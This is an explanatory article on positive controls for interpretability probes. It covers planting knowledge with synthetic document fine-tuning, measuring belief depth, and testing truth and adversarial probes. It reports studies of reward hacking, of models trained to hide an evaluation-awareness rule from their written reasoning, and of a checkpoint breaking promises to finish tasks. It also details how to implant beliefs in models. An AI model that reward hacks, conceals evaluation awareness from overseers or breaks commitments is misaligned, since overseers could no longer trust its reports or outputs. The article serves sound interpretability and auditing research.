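# Planted-knowledge positive controls for probes of neural network representations

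## Why an empty search result needs a positive control

A planted-knowledge positive control tests the tools that researchers use to look for knowledge inside a neural network. The researchers train something known into a network, run their usual tools on that network, and count how often the tools find the planted knowledge. The count matters most when the same tools find nothing in another network.

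Suppose a developer trains a language model only on mathematics and chemistry and wants to confirm that it has learned nothing about human minds. An auditor fits a small classifier to the model's internal states and tests whether it can predict what a person in a short story believes. On a yes-or-no question, the classifier is right half the time, which is no better than chance. The model could lack any knowledge of what other people believe. But the classifier could also score 50% if the model has that knowledge and the auditor looked in the wrong layer, worded the stories badly, or used a classifier too simple for the form the knowledge takes.

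### Probes and feature searches

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for every word or word fragment of the input. These vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some labelled property from the activations.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, built a probe for the property in the example, though they applied it to ordinary models with ordinary training data. In one of their stories a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement follows, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and the label records whether Noor believes it. The probe is a logistic regression:

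$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at the end of the text, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $x$, and $b$ is an offset. The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, so $\hat{y}$ is an estimated probability that the statement is true from Noor's point of view. Training on labelled stories adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model.

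Accuracy depends on the cutoff between yes and no. Many papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every attention head in the model Mistral-7B. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. The probes for Noor's belief had chance accuracy on most heads, but over 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers. An auditor who sampled only heads with chance accuracy would have found nothing, even though the model contained the information.

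Asking the model directly would not have settled the matter either. Mistral-7B answered only 33% of direct two-choice questions about false beliefs correctly. When Zhu and colleagues pushed its activations along a direction taken from their probes, the figure rose to 66%, though accuracy fell somewhat on the stories where Noor's belief was true. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work found that representations of other people's beliefs also change with prompt changes that should not matter.

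A probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It approximates an activation vector $h$ as $Dz$, where $D$ is a large learned dictionary of directions and $z$ is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

so the SAE pays for a poor reconstruction and also, at a rate set by $\lambda$, for large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers (or other models) guess its meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature search is an open-ended look through such features, or through other readouts of a model's internals, for a concept nobody has labelled in advance.

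A feature search can also miss a concept that is present in the activations, because the concept may have no clear entry of its own in the SAE's dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that roughly 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE can be dead features, which almost never activate. It also describes absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction.

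According to the survey, low probe accuracy, such as the 50% score, suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. Barez and colleagues count inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing.

### Why anyone would want to show absence

This is usually a minor problem because most probing papers try to show that something is present. It is a serious problem for domain-restricted models, which developers train to know one subject area and to lack knowledge of others. Here, the excluded subjects are people, minds and the model itself.

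The case for leaving people out goes back at least to 2019, when *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, urged caution about advanced AI systems that model humans. Its main argument concerns audits. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of people, the fact that the design looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because it fits what the inspectors approve of, and the inspection is no longer independent of the design.

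Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A faulty system seems more dangerous if it can predict which errors humans will overlook, and they place modelling humans "very close to human manipulation in design space". They give less weight to the concern that a good enough simulation of a person might itself matter morally or behave as an agent. They don't present any of these arguments as decisive, and they concede that a system without human models may be hard to put to use.

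The motive for leaving out the model itself is somewhat different and is backed by an experiment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without most discussion of AI systems in the training text. Their filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Prompted to answer as an AI assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios and the filtered one in 31%. With added stories about well-behaved AI systems, the rate was 9%, so filtering isn't obviously the best remedy. The filtered model still had basic knowledge about AI, so it is at most a partial case of leaving that knowledge out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly filtered out documents related to biological threats so that the model would durably lack that knowledge.

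Filtering data about people out of a training set makes it more likely that a model has no knowledge of people, but someone still has to look inside the model to check, because such data turns up in places that don't look like it. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Similarly, a chemistry textbook reflects its authors' expectations about what students will get wrong.

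Researchers who claim that knowledge is absent would have to show, roughly, that the model carries no more than some stated amount of knowledge about the named subjects, in any form it could use. No search could support a claim of exactly zero. They also have to define the subjects carefully. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how a 14-billion-parameter model handles stories about false beliefs. It reports a population of attention heads that tracks divergence between a representation and the current state of the world, whether the representation is a person's belief or an outdated photograph. A model trained only on mathematics and chemistry might well develop something similar to track superseded values. It seems wrong to call that knowledge of minds, but a probe for false beliefs might respond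 to it. Researchers therefore have to specify whether their claim of absence covers such general mechanisms or only what is specific to people.

### False alarms and misses

Laboratory sciences deal with empty results by running controls. A negative control is a test on a case known to lack what is sought, and it shows how often the method raises a false alarm. A positive control is a test on a case known to contain it, and it shows whether the method can find it at all. Four outcomes are possible:

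| | Knowledge present | Knowledge absent |
|---|---|---|
| Method reports knowledge | hit | false alarm |
| Method reports nothing | miss | correct rejection |

Sensitivity is the share of the left-hand column that the method gets right, or hits ÷ (hits + misses). The false-positive rate is the share of the right-hand column that it gets wrong, or false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections).

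The auditor's 50% belongs in the bottom row, and the developer would like it to be a correct rejection. How much the result favours that reading depends on sensitivity. Take a method with a false-positive rate of 5%, which comes back empty on 95% of models that lack the knowledge. If its sensitivity is 95%, it also comes back empty on 5% of models that have the knowledge, so an empty result is 19 times as likely where the knowledge is absent. If its sensitivity is 10%, it comes back empty on 90% of the models that have the knowledge, and an empty result tells the auditor almost nothing. (These rates are invented. Nobody can read the real ones off the empty result itself.)

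Probing research does have a standard safeguard, and one might hope that it covers this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were worried about probes that score well because the probe has learned the task by itself, with little help from the representation. Their remedy is a second task with the same set of possible answers but meaningless labels. For part-of-speech tagging, every word in the vocabulary draws one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever the word occurs. No knowledge of grammar helps with that. A probe can only do well by memorising which word got which tag. They then define

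$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

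*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that assigning each word a fixed random tag makes a rather trivial task, which a pure memoriser solves best. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses selectivity, but computes it with AUROC instead of accuracy.

False alarms also happen in practice. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined published scores for evaluation awareness, which measure how well a model's activations separate test prompts from ordinary requests. Noël rebuilt the probe direction with scrambled labels, so that it carried no information about testing. Across four models and two prompt formats, the scrambled direction still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. This is probably due largely to differences in surface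 wording between the two sets of prompts, since a classifier given only word counts could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993.

But all of this concerns the top row of the table. If we run a control task on the mathematics-and-chemistry model, the probe scores 50% on the real labels and perhaps 50% on the random ones, so selectivity is zero. That would happen if the model contained no knowledge of other people's beliefs, but also if it contained plenty and the probe was reading the wrong layer.

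If anything, choosing probes by selectivity makes them more likely to miss information that is present, because it favours simpler probes. When Hewitt and Liang had probes predict which word in a sentence depends on which, the simplest probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, and a more complex one scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. Yet they concluded that the simplest probe could not extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. Accepting such misses is sensible when the aim is to avoid claiming too much structure, but they weaken a claim that there is none.

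### The steps of a planted control

Measuring a probe's sensitivity requires cases where the knowledge is known to be present. In a neural network, the most direct way to get such cases is to plant the knowledge.

1. Plant. Researchers take copies of a model and train a chosen piece of knowledge into some of them, for instance by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They vary the dose, meaning how much of this training each copy gets. Other copies get comparable training without the planted knowledge and serve as negative controls.
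2. Check. They confirm by some separate route, usually by questioning the model, that the knowledge took. If it didn't, a probe that finds nothing is correct, and counting it as a miss would make the method look worse than it is.
3. Search blind. Whoever runs the probes and feature searches doesn't know which copies carry the knowledge, and for an open-ended search doesn't know what the knowledge is. They also fix their prompts, layers and thresholds beforehand, using the same settings as for the restricted model. There is a lot of room for hindsight otherwise: when Noël changed only how the contrasting prompts were framed, across 36 combinations, the correlation between a model's size and its score ran from −0.99 to +0.94.
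4. Count. Hits and misses on the planted copies give the sensitivity, and false alarms on the others give the false-positive rate. With several doses, the researchers can also estimate a detection limit, the smallest dose that the method detects with a stated probability such as 95%.
5. Infer. They return to the restricted model and its empty result. If the same search finds a given dose of planted knowledge 95% of the time, its silence is evidence against a comparable amount of knowledge in the restricted model. How strong that evidence is depends on the word "comparable", because a fact added in a short burst of extra training may be easier to find, or harder, than something a model picked up gradually from chemistry textbooks.

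## Planting the knowledge and checking that it took

Synthetic document fine-tuning adds knowledge to a language model the same way the model got most of its existing knowledge, by training on documents. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) set out a pipeline for this in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) refined it in *Believe It or Not* and tested how deeply models believe the planted facts. Both groups mostly planted false facts, which suit a positive control in an ordinary model because a newly invented claim almost certainly wasn't in the earlier training data.

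### From one description to 40,000 documents

One of Slocum and colleagues' false facts is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The pipeline turns a claim like this into a training set in six steps.

1. The researchers write a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. For the traders it includes an invented discoverer (Elena Marconi, in 2018), an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans, and a hedge fund that profits from the effect. The detail settles questions that a bare claim would leave open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, would a year still be as long?
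2. A language model condenses the universe context into a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, the language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
4. It expands each type into specific document ideas.
5. It writes several full documents for each idea. Slocum and colleagues' documents average about 500 tokens (words or word fragments).
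6. It criticises and rewrites each document. Wang and colleagues first reported that this revision made a large difference. In June 2025 they added a correction: a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helps only modestly.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) started from 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type. They produced 164,470 documents from the resulting 33,000 ideas. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating 40,000 documents with a small commercial model at about $80.

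The documents don't have to be realistic. When Slocum and colleagues varied them, consistency with the universe context and plain statement of the claim mattered much more than realism, and replacing real institutions with fictional ones made no difference. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about the fact nearly as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much worse at using the fact in indirectly related tasks.

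For the training itself, Slocum and colleagues usually start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, and plant one fact at a time. They mix 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train on both as if they were pretraining text, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{t > m} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. Every synthetic document opens with a short tag of $m$ tokens. The sum leaves the tag out, which researchers call masking, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. The tag still sits in front of everything the model has to predict, though, so the model learns to turn to the planted subject when the tag is there. The tag and the web pages together keep the fact from surfacing in answers to unrelated questions, which would make it artificially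 easy to find.

Most of these runs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. With the usual $r = 64$, LoRA trains about 1 million numbers for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix instead of 67 million. Wang and colleagues found that training all the weights planted their least plausible facts more firmly than LoRA did.

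### Other ways to plant

The most obvious alternative is to train the model on demonstrations, example conversations where the assistant uses the planted knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found that this worked as well as documents if they also trained on the user's half of the conversation. Training on the assistant's half alone, which is standard practice, weakened the effect. Demonstrations can also take the form of documents. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) describes a corpus that mixes third-party accounts of a model called ATLAS-9 with demonstrations in the form of API logs and exam transcripts containing ATLAS-9's own outputs.

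Preference training shows the model two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. It is better suited to changing how a model uses its knowledge than to adding new knowledge. Donnelly and colleagues first planted a rule with documents, then used demonstrations and preference pairs to stop the model from discussing the rule in its written reasoning.

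Researchers can also edit the weights directly. AlphaEdit, the method Slocum and colleagues tested, looks for the layer that holds an association such as "the usual temperature for baking a cake is 350°F". It then computes a change to that layer that links the same subject to a new object, here 450°F. The method suits single sentences, so Slocum and colleagues had to split each universe context into one-sentence claims. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a fact without the rest.

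Prompting puts the claim in the text the model processes before each question. It doesn't change the weights, and a probe that finds the claim may only be detecting the words of the prompt, so prompting is more useful as a comparison than as a way of planting knowledge.

Finally, researchers can add the material during pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with their stories about well-behaved AI systems. This is closest to how a domain-restricted model would pick up unwanted knowledge, but it takes a separate pretraining run for every dose. Researchers who can't do that many runs can take some reassurance from Wang and colleagues, who found that synthetic documents taught models about as much as the same number of tokens of real news articles about events after the models' knowledge cutoff. However, both kinds of text came at the end of training, so the comparison doesn't show the effect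 of timing.

### Did the knowledge take?

Suppose researchers plant a fact in 20 copies of a model, and their probe finds it in 12. If all 20 copies learned the fact, the probe's sensitivity is 60%. But when the researchers question the models, five of the eight copies in which the probe found nothing show no sign of the fact. If those five never learned it, the probe's results for them were correct, and its sensitivity is 12 out of 15, or 80%.

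However, counting only confirmed copies may exclude some that carry the knowledge, because a model can have it and still fail the questions, as Mistral-7B did in Zhu and colleagues' work on false beliefs. It is probably safest to report both figures, 60% of all planted copies and 80% of confirmed ones, and to leave the five doubtful copies out of the negative controls.

Wang and colleagues check for a planted fact with four kinds of question. Two are multiple choice: the options always include the true version of the fact in one, but may omit it in the other. The third is an open question, and a second language model judges whether the answer fits the false version or the true one. In the hardest, the model is given full descriptions of both versions and has to reason about which is more likely.

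Slocum and colleagues go further and measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one that the model learned in ordinary pretraining. Part of their test uses probes on the model's activations. A positive control can't use that part as its check, because admitting only those models on which a probe succeeds would guarantee that probes look sensitive. The behavioural part covers generality (does the model use the fact where it is relevant?) and robustness (does the fact survive a challenge?). For the false fact that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the generality tests look like this:

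- Downstream tasks: the model writes code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe.
- Causal implications: it answers a question about heat safety in commercial bakeries, which doesn't mention the fact.
- Fermi estimates: it makes a rough calculation of a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last, which depends in turn on how hot they run.

To test robustness, they tell the model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also ask it to criticise a passage that assumes the planted fact, and have a second model argue against the fact in a four-turn debate.

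Training on documents and prompting both did well on generality, while direct edits mostly failed. Under pressure from another model, prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, changed its position on the claim during reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

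How well the planting worked depended heavily on how plausible the fact was to begin with. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 facts into four groups:

| Group | Facts | Example | Behaviour after training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | The fact took, but the untrained model already favoured many of these claims |
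| Events before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 | The model used the fact in tasks and mostly kept it under pressure |
| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | Much the same |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weaker in tasks, and brittle under criticism |

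The claim about Fibonacci traders is one of the subtle falsehoods. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to repair an automated trading program, it proposed modelling the traders' unconscious attraction to Fibonacci levels and cited Marconi's 2018 research, although the request had mentioned neither.

In the gravity example, the trained model applied the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had learned the claim but did not consistently treat it as true. That makes it a fair test case for a tool that looks for any trace of a subject. A truth probe, however, separates statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false, so it may be correct if it fails to classify the law as true in this model.

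Researchers can partly predict which facts can be planted successfully. Before training the model on the facts, Slocum and colleagues gave it two-option questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility were much weaker predictors.

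A model might also only pretend to believe the planted fact. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling a model that had not been trained on a fact to pretend it was true. The model scored well on direct questions, but its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Direct questions alone are therefore a poor check, and the challenges help detect pretence.

A planted belief can pass every behavioural test and still not be equivalent to a natural one. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack often become misaligned in other ways too. Jose and Stastny used about 56,000 documents to plant the belief that reward hacking is acceptable, and the model expressed the belief in every kind of test, including debate.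 They then trained the model to reward hack. It became more misaligned than models without the planted belief, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against 0.25 to 0.36, whereas an explicit instruction that reward hacking is acceptable would have kept it otherwise aligned.

In a second experiment, they planted a link between reward hacking and particular ethical views previously unconnected with it. This time, later training generalised as the documents implied. Their explanation is that documents can add a new association but are less effective at overriding an old one. If that's right, planting knowledge is more likely to work in a domain-restricted model, which should have few existing associations about people to override. The explanation also suggests that a false fact that contradicts a general model's existing knowledge may be a poor stand-in for knowledge that a restricted model learned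 without any such conflict.

### Expression rate and dose

The expression rate is the share of relevant prompts for which a model's answer shows the planted knowledge or behaviour. It depends on three choices.

Whether the planted knowledge appears to have taken depends on which prompts are used to check it. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised that it was being evaluated. With a system prompt identifying it as one of the models that follow this rule, it added the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. When the system prompt also stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The model had learned the rule but rarely recognised HarmBench prompts as an evaluation. Researchers who had checked only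 on HarmBench, without that statement, would have concluded that the planting had failed.

The measured expression rate also depends on how unclear answers and declined questions are handled. Slocum and colleagues drop answers that their judge labels ambiguous. For events near or after the knowledge cutoff, Wang and colleagues count only the questions that the model agrees to answer. Their fine-tuned models declined about 20% of these questions, and the models without fine-tuning declined about 50%. If a model gets 100 questions, declines 20 and answers 60 in line with the planted fact, its expression rate is 60% of all questions or 75% of answered ones.

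The baseline also matters. If a copy of the model that was not trained on a claim already agrees with it 60% of the time, an expression rate of 80% is a gain of only 20 percentage points. The true events after the knowledge cutoff were surprising, so a model that had not been trained on them often gave the false version a higher probability.

The simplest way to vary the dose is to change the number of documents. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief in a fact typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief in the subtle falsehoods and in the events before the cutoff was high on the simpler tests, while belief in the egregious falsehoods kept rising with more documents.

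How well training plants a fact depends on more than the number of documents. Wang and colleagues found that several passes over the same documents strengthened belief. Slocum and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed and cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, so the model saw each one about 20 times. Belief in the more plausible facts hardly fell. For one egregious fact, about a comment that programmers supposedly use to make reviewers skip code, belief on open questions fell from 80% to 50%. The size of the LoRA correction also matters. At rank 1, a single pass over 40,000 documents planted facts poorly, but ten passes planted them well.

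Corpus size also varies widely between studies. Slocum and colleagues usually use about 20 million tokens, Donnelly and colleagues used about 90 million, and Jose and Stastny used about 200 million. The corpus in *Model Organisms of Collusion* has about 310 million tokens for five behaviours, and a fifth of it is ordinary web text. A useful report of a dose therefore gives at least the number of different documents, their total length, the number of passes and the share of other text. It should also give the expression rate, since two models with the same dose can learn very different amounts.

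### Facts, concepts and abilities

Nearly all of this evidence comes from planting facts in general-purpose models. Anyone testing whether a mathematics-and-chemistry model lacks knowledge of people has to consider at least three kinds of thing to plant.

A fact combines concepts that the model already has. Llama has learned plenty about children, dreams, colours and learning to talk, and the documents about black-and-white dreams only connect these in a new way. A new concept is something the model could not previously represent, such as false belief, the idea that a person can take something to be so when it isn't. An ability is a procedure that the model can apply to new cases, such as keeping track of what each character in a story has and hasn't seen. A model could have the concept of false belief well enough to complete textbook definitions correctly and still lose track of who saw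 the milk being swapped.

The starting model determines which of these the researchers are planting. In Llama, the 40,000 documents about children's dreams plant one fact. In a model trained only on mathematics and chemistry, the same documents would first have to supply the concepts of a child, a dream and an experience of colour. The model might acquire some of these concepts, or it might learn only that "black and white" tends to follow "children dream in", and then fail every Fermi estimate. Researchers cannot plant the concept of false belief in Mistral-7B, because Zhu and colleagues' probes already find it there, and extra training could only strengthen it.

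So the general model is convenient for planting facts, but it can't serve as a test case for a model acquiring a basic social concept. For that, the researchers need to start from the restricted model or a similar model with the same restrictions. They can then plant true knowledge as well as false, since the model is supposed to lack both.

The standard recipe has to change for a restricted model. Half of Slocum and colleagues' training mix is web text, which is full of information about people. This adds almost nothing to what Llama knows, but the 40,000 web pages would give a restricted model a large, uncontrolled amount of the knowledge that the experiment is meant to add in measured amounts. The additional text should come from the model's own mathematics and chemistry data instead. The synthetic documents also leak this knowledge, since a news article on any subject includes reporters,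 quotations and disagreements. Restricting the documents to a few dry formats would reduce the leakage, but also the variety that helps a model use a planted fact outside the documents. The only clean solution may be to give the comparison models the same leakage.

### Example sets for persons, minds and self

Most checks compare the planted model with two others. An unplanted twin is an untouched copy of the same starting model. A sham-trained model gets the same training as the planted one, with the same number of documents in the same formats, but its documents lack the planted knowledge.

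The sham controls for changes from extra training that are unrelated to the planted knowledge. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that planting a false fact in a 3-billion-parameter model also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same, though an 8-billion-parameter model was more stable.

A pair of models planted with opposite claims is sometimes even more informative. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) planted opposite beliefs in two copies of a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model. The documents for the first copy described the automated grader as rewarding task completion, and those for the second described it as rewarding honesty. The first copy broke a promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time, and the second 9%. In an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, both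 well below the rate before any planting. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient. Comparing either copy only with an untouched one would have mixed this effect with the effect of the claim.

The following sets are illustrations, and only the third borrows from published experiments.

For persons, an experimenter can start from a general model and plant the false regularity that people keep to the left on stairs, even in countries where they keep to the right on the pavement. The sham documents are also about stairs, but discuss materials, slopes and building codes. An opposite-claim copy learns that people keep to the right. Direct questions are easy to write. For indirect ones, the experimenter can ask which side of a station's steps wears out first, where a sign should go so that people walking up will pass close to it, or what it would cost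 to replace only the worn half of each step across a city's stations. The first indirect question doesn't mention walking habits, so a correct answer is reasonable evidence that the model can use the planted fact and hasn't just memorised sentences.

For minds, researchers can plant the ability to track a person's beliefs in the restricted model, using a setting familiar from its training. In the training stories, a technician fills a flask with ethanol and leaves the room, and a colleague replaces the ethanol with methanol. Each story ends with what the technician expects to find in the flask. In half of them, the technician watches the replacement through a window. This half is essential because these are the only stories that a model gets wrong if it has merely learned to name the original liquid.

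The sham stories have the same flask and the same replacement but no technician. They end with the word on the flask's label, and somebody updates the label in half of the stories. A probe that responds equally to the planted model and the sham-trained one detects only a general mechanism for out-of-date information, like the one Sahin and colleagues describe. To check that the planted model learned the ability, the researchers would test it on new stories with different objects, longer chains of events, and two technicians who have seen different things.

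To plant knowledge about the model itself, researchers must also get the model to connect the description with itself. Donnelly and colleagues' documents describe a fictional family of models, the X100 series, that add the section sign to their answers when they believe someone is evaluating them. On their own, these documents teach only a fact about some AI system. The connection came from later training and, in some conditions, from a system prompt telling the model that it was an X100. In a related experiment, researchers at Anthropic made the connection more directly by writing documents about Claude, the company's own model. They used two opposing sets of documents, one in which Claude never reward hacks and one in which it often does. Neither set included demonstrations.

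A name would presumably have no effect at first on a restricted model that knows nothing about itself. The documents would have to establish that a model exists, that it has this name, and that it is producing the present text. The unplanted twin shows how such a model answers questions about itself without these documents. One sham-trained model gets documents that describe X100 models adding the sign to every answer longer than 200 words, which plants a rule about the model that is unrelated to evaluation.

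A second sham would be a copy that learns from demonstrations to add the sign to anything that looks like an exam, but never trains on a document about X100 models. Donnelly and colleagues' model added the sign on 90.8% of MMLU questions even without a system prompt. Some of that 90.8% could come from habit rather than self-knowledge, because their later training had also directly rewarded adding the sign on test questions. The sham would show how much of the rate a habit alone can produce.

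## Supervised probes tested on planted facts

One planted fact provides few labelled examples, so a probe for that fact alone would be hard to train. Researchers instead train truth probes on true and false statements about general knowledge, then apply them to statements about the planted fact. Slocum and colleagues tried this on their 24 false facts, then ran a stricter test with probes trained to detect planted falsehoods.

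### Truth probes trained on general knowledge

The training statements came from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real entities into 14 categories. A typical item contains a description of Líneas Aéreas La Urraca as a Colombian airline, two possible categories such as "company" and "plant", and an answer naming one of them. Slocum and colleagues ran 200 of these true and false statements through the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama model, recorded the layer 35 activations at the last token, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The probe also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

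The test for a planted fact turns each multiple-choice question about it into two statements, one per answer. For gravity, one statement gives the original inverse square law and the other gives the planted inverse cube law. A question counts in favour of the planted fact only if the probe classifies the planted answer as true and the original answer as false. Without the second condition, a probe that classified every statement about gravity as true would count as detecting the planted fact.

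Except for the most egregious facts, those planted with documents met the condition on a high share of questions. So in most cases the training had also made the probe classify the original fact as false.

Prompted models also scored high, but their scores fell further than those of models trained on documents when a system prompt told the model to scrutinise its beliefs. The probe gave more moderate scores on ordinary chat exchanges about the planted facts, but on these it often favoured the false version in the unedited model too. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe transfers less well to chats.

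### Probes trained to catch planted falsehoods

A planted fact can resemble a true one on a general truth probe but still differ from it in some other direction. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained "adversarial probes" to find any direction that separates planted falsehoods from truths.

They planted 20 false facts and 20 true facts in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 40,000 documents for each fact, and added 20 unplanted facts for a total of 60 topics, each with true and false statements. They trained a linear probe on layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones on 59 topics, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for every topic. Without the planted true facts, a probe could do well by detecting any trace of synthetic documents and classifying the statements that show it as false.

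| Group of planted falsehoods | General truth probe (70B model) | Adversarial probe (8B model) |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | Mostly reads the planted version as true | Fails to identify any as false |
| Events before the cutoff | Mostly reads the planted version as true | Fails on three of five |
| Subtle falsehoods | Mostly reads the planted version as true | Identifies them as false |
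| Egregious falsehoods | Less often reads the planted version as true | Identifies them as false |

When Slocum and colleagues removed the planted true facts from the probe's training set, the probe could use the shortcut, and it detected more of the events before the cutoff. It still missed some of these and all of the events after the cutoff.

They describe the facts that escaped detection as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The test showed only that a probe trained on 59 topics, at one layer of one model, failed to generalise to the sixtieth. A direction specific to the held-out topic could still separate the two, as could a general direction that takes more than 59 topics to learn.

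The successful detections are also ambiguous, because a model may represent a planted fact differently without disbelieving it. To see what such a probe relies on, Slocum and colleagues compared a similar probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Some of the closest matches were expected, such as features for conspiracy theories and false geography. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to words for what is normal and conventional. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have been detecting their excited tone.

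### Truth is not the same as presence

The general truth probe measures whether a model represents a claim the way it represents true claims. The adversarial probe measures whether planted falsehoods can be distinguished from truths, so when it misses one, the planting counts as a success. Neither probe was designed to show whether a concept is present in a model.

An unedited Llama model represents the inverse cube law well enough to explain what it would imply and why it is wrong, and a truth probe should give the law a low score. In a model that had never learned any physics, the law might also get a low score, or a high one, because a linear probe returns a number for any input. An auditor could therefore learn very little about whether a model has any knowledge of minds from a low truth score on "people can hold false beliefs".

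A better test of presence applies the same probe to the same statements in a planted model and its unplanted twin. Let $s_M(a)$ be the probe's score for the planted answer in model $M$, and $s_M(b)$ its score for the original answer. The effect of planting, averaged over questions, is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\Big[\big(s_{\text{planted}}(a) - s_{\text{planted}}(b)\big) - \big(s_{\text{unplanted}}(a) - s_{\text{unplanted}}(b)\big)\Big]$$

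If the planted answer's score rises from 0.05 to 0.30 and the original answer's score does not change, the probe has detected the planting, even though it still classifies the planted answer as false. A sham-trained copy can replace the twin. For an ability, such as tracking what a technician expects to find in a flask, researchers would instead use the same procedure to fit a probe for that expectation in each model, then compare the probes' accuracy on new stories.

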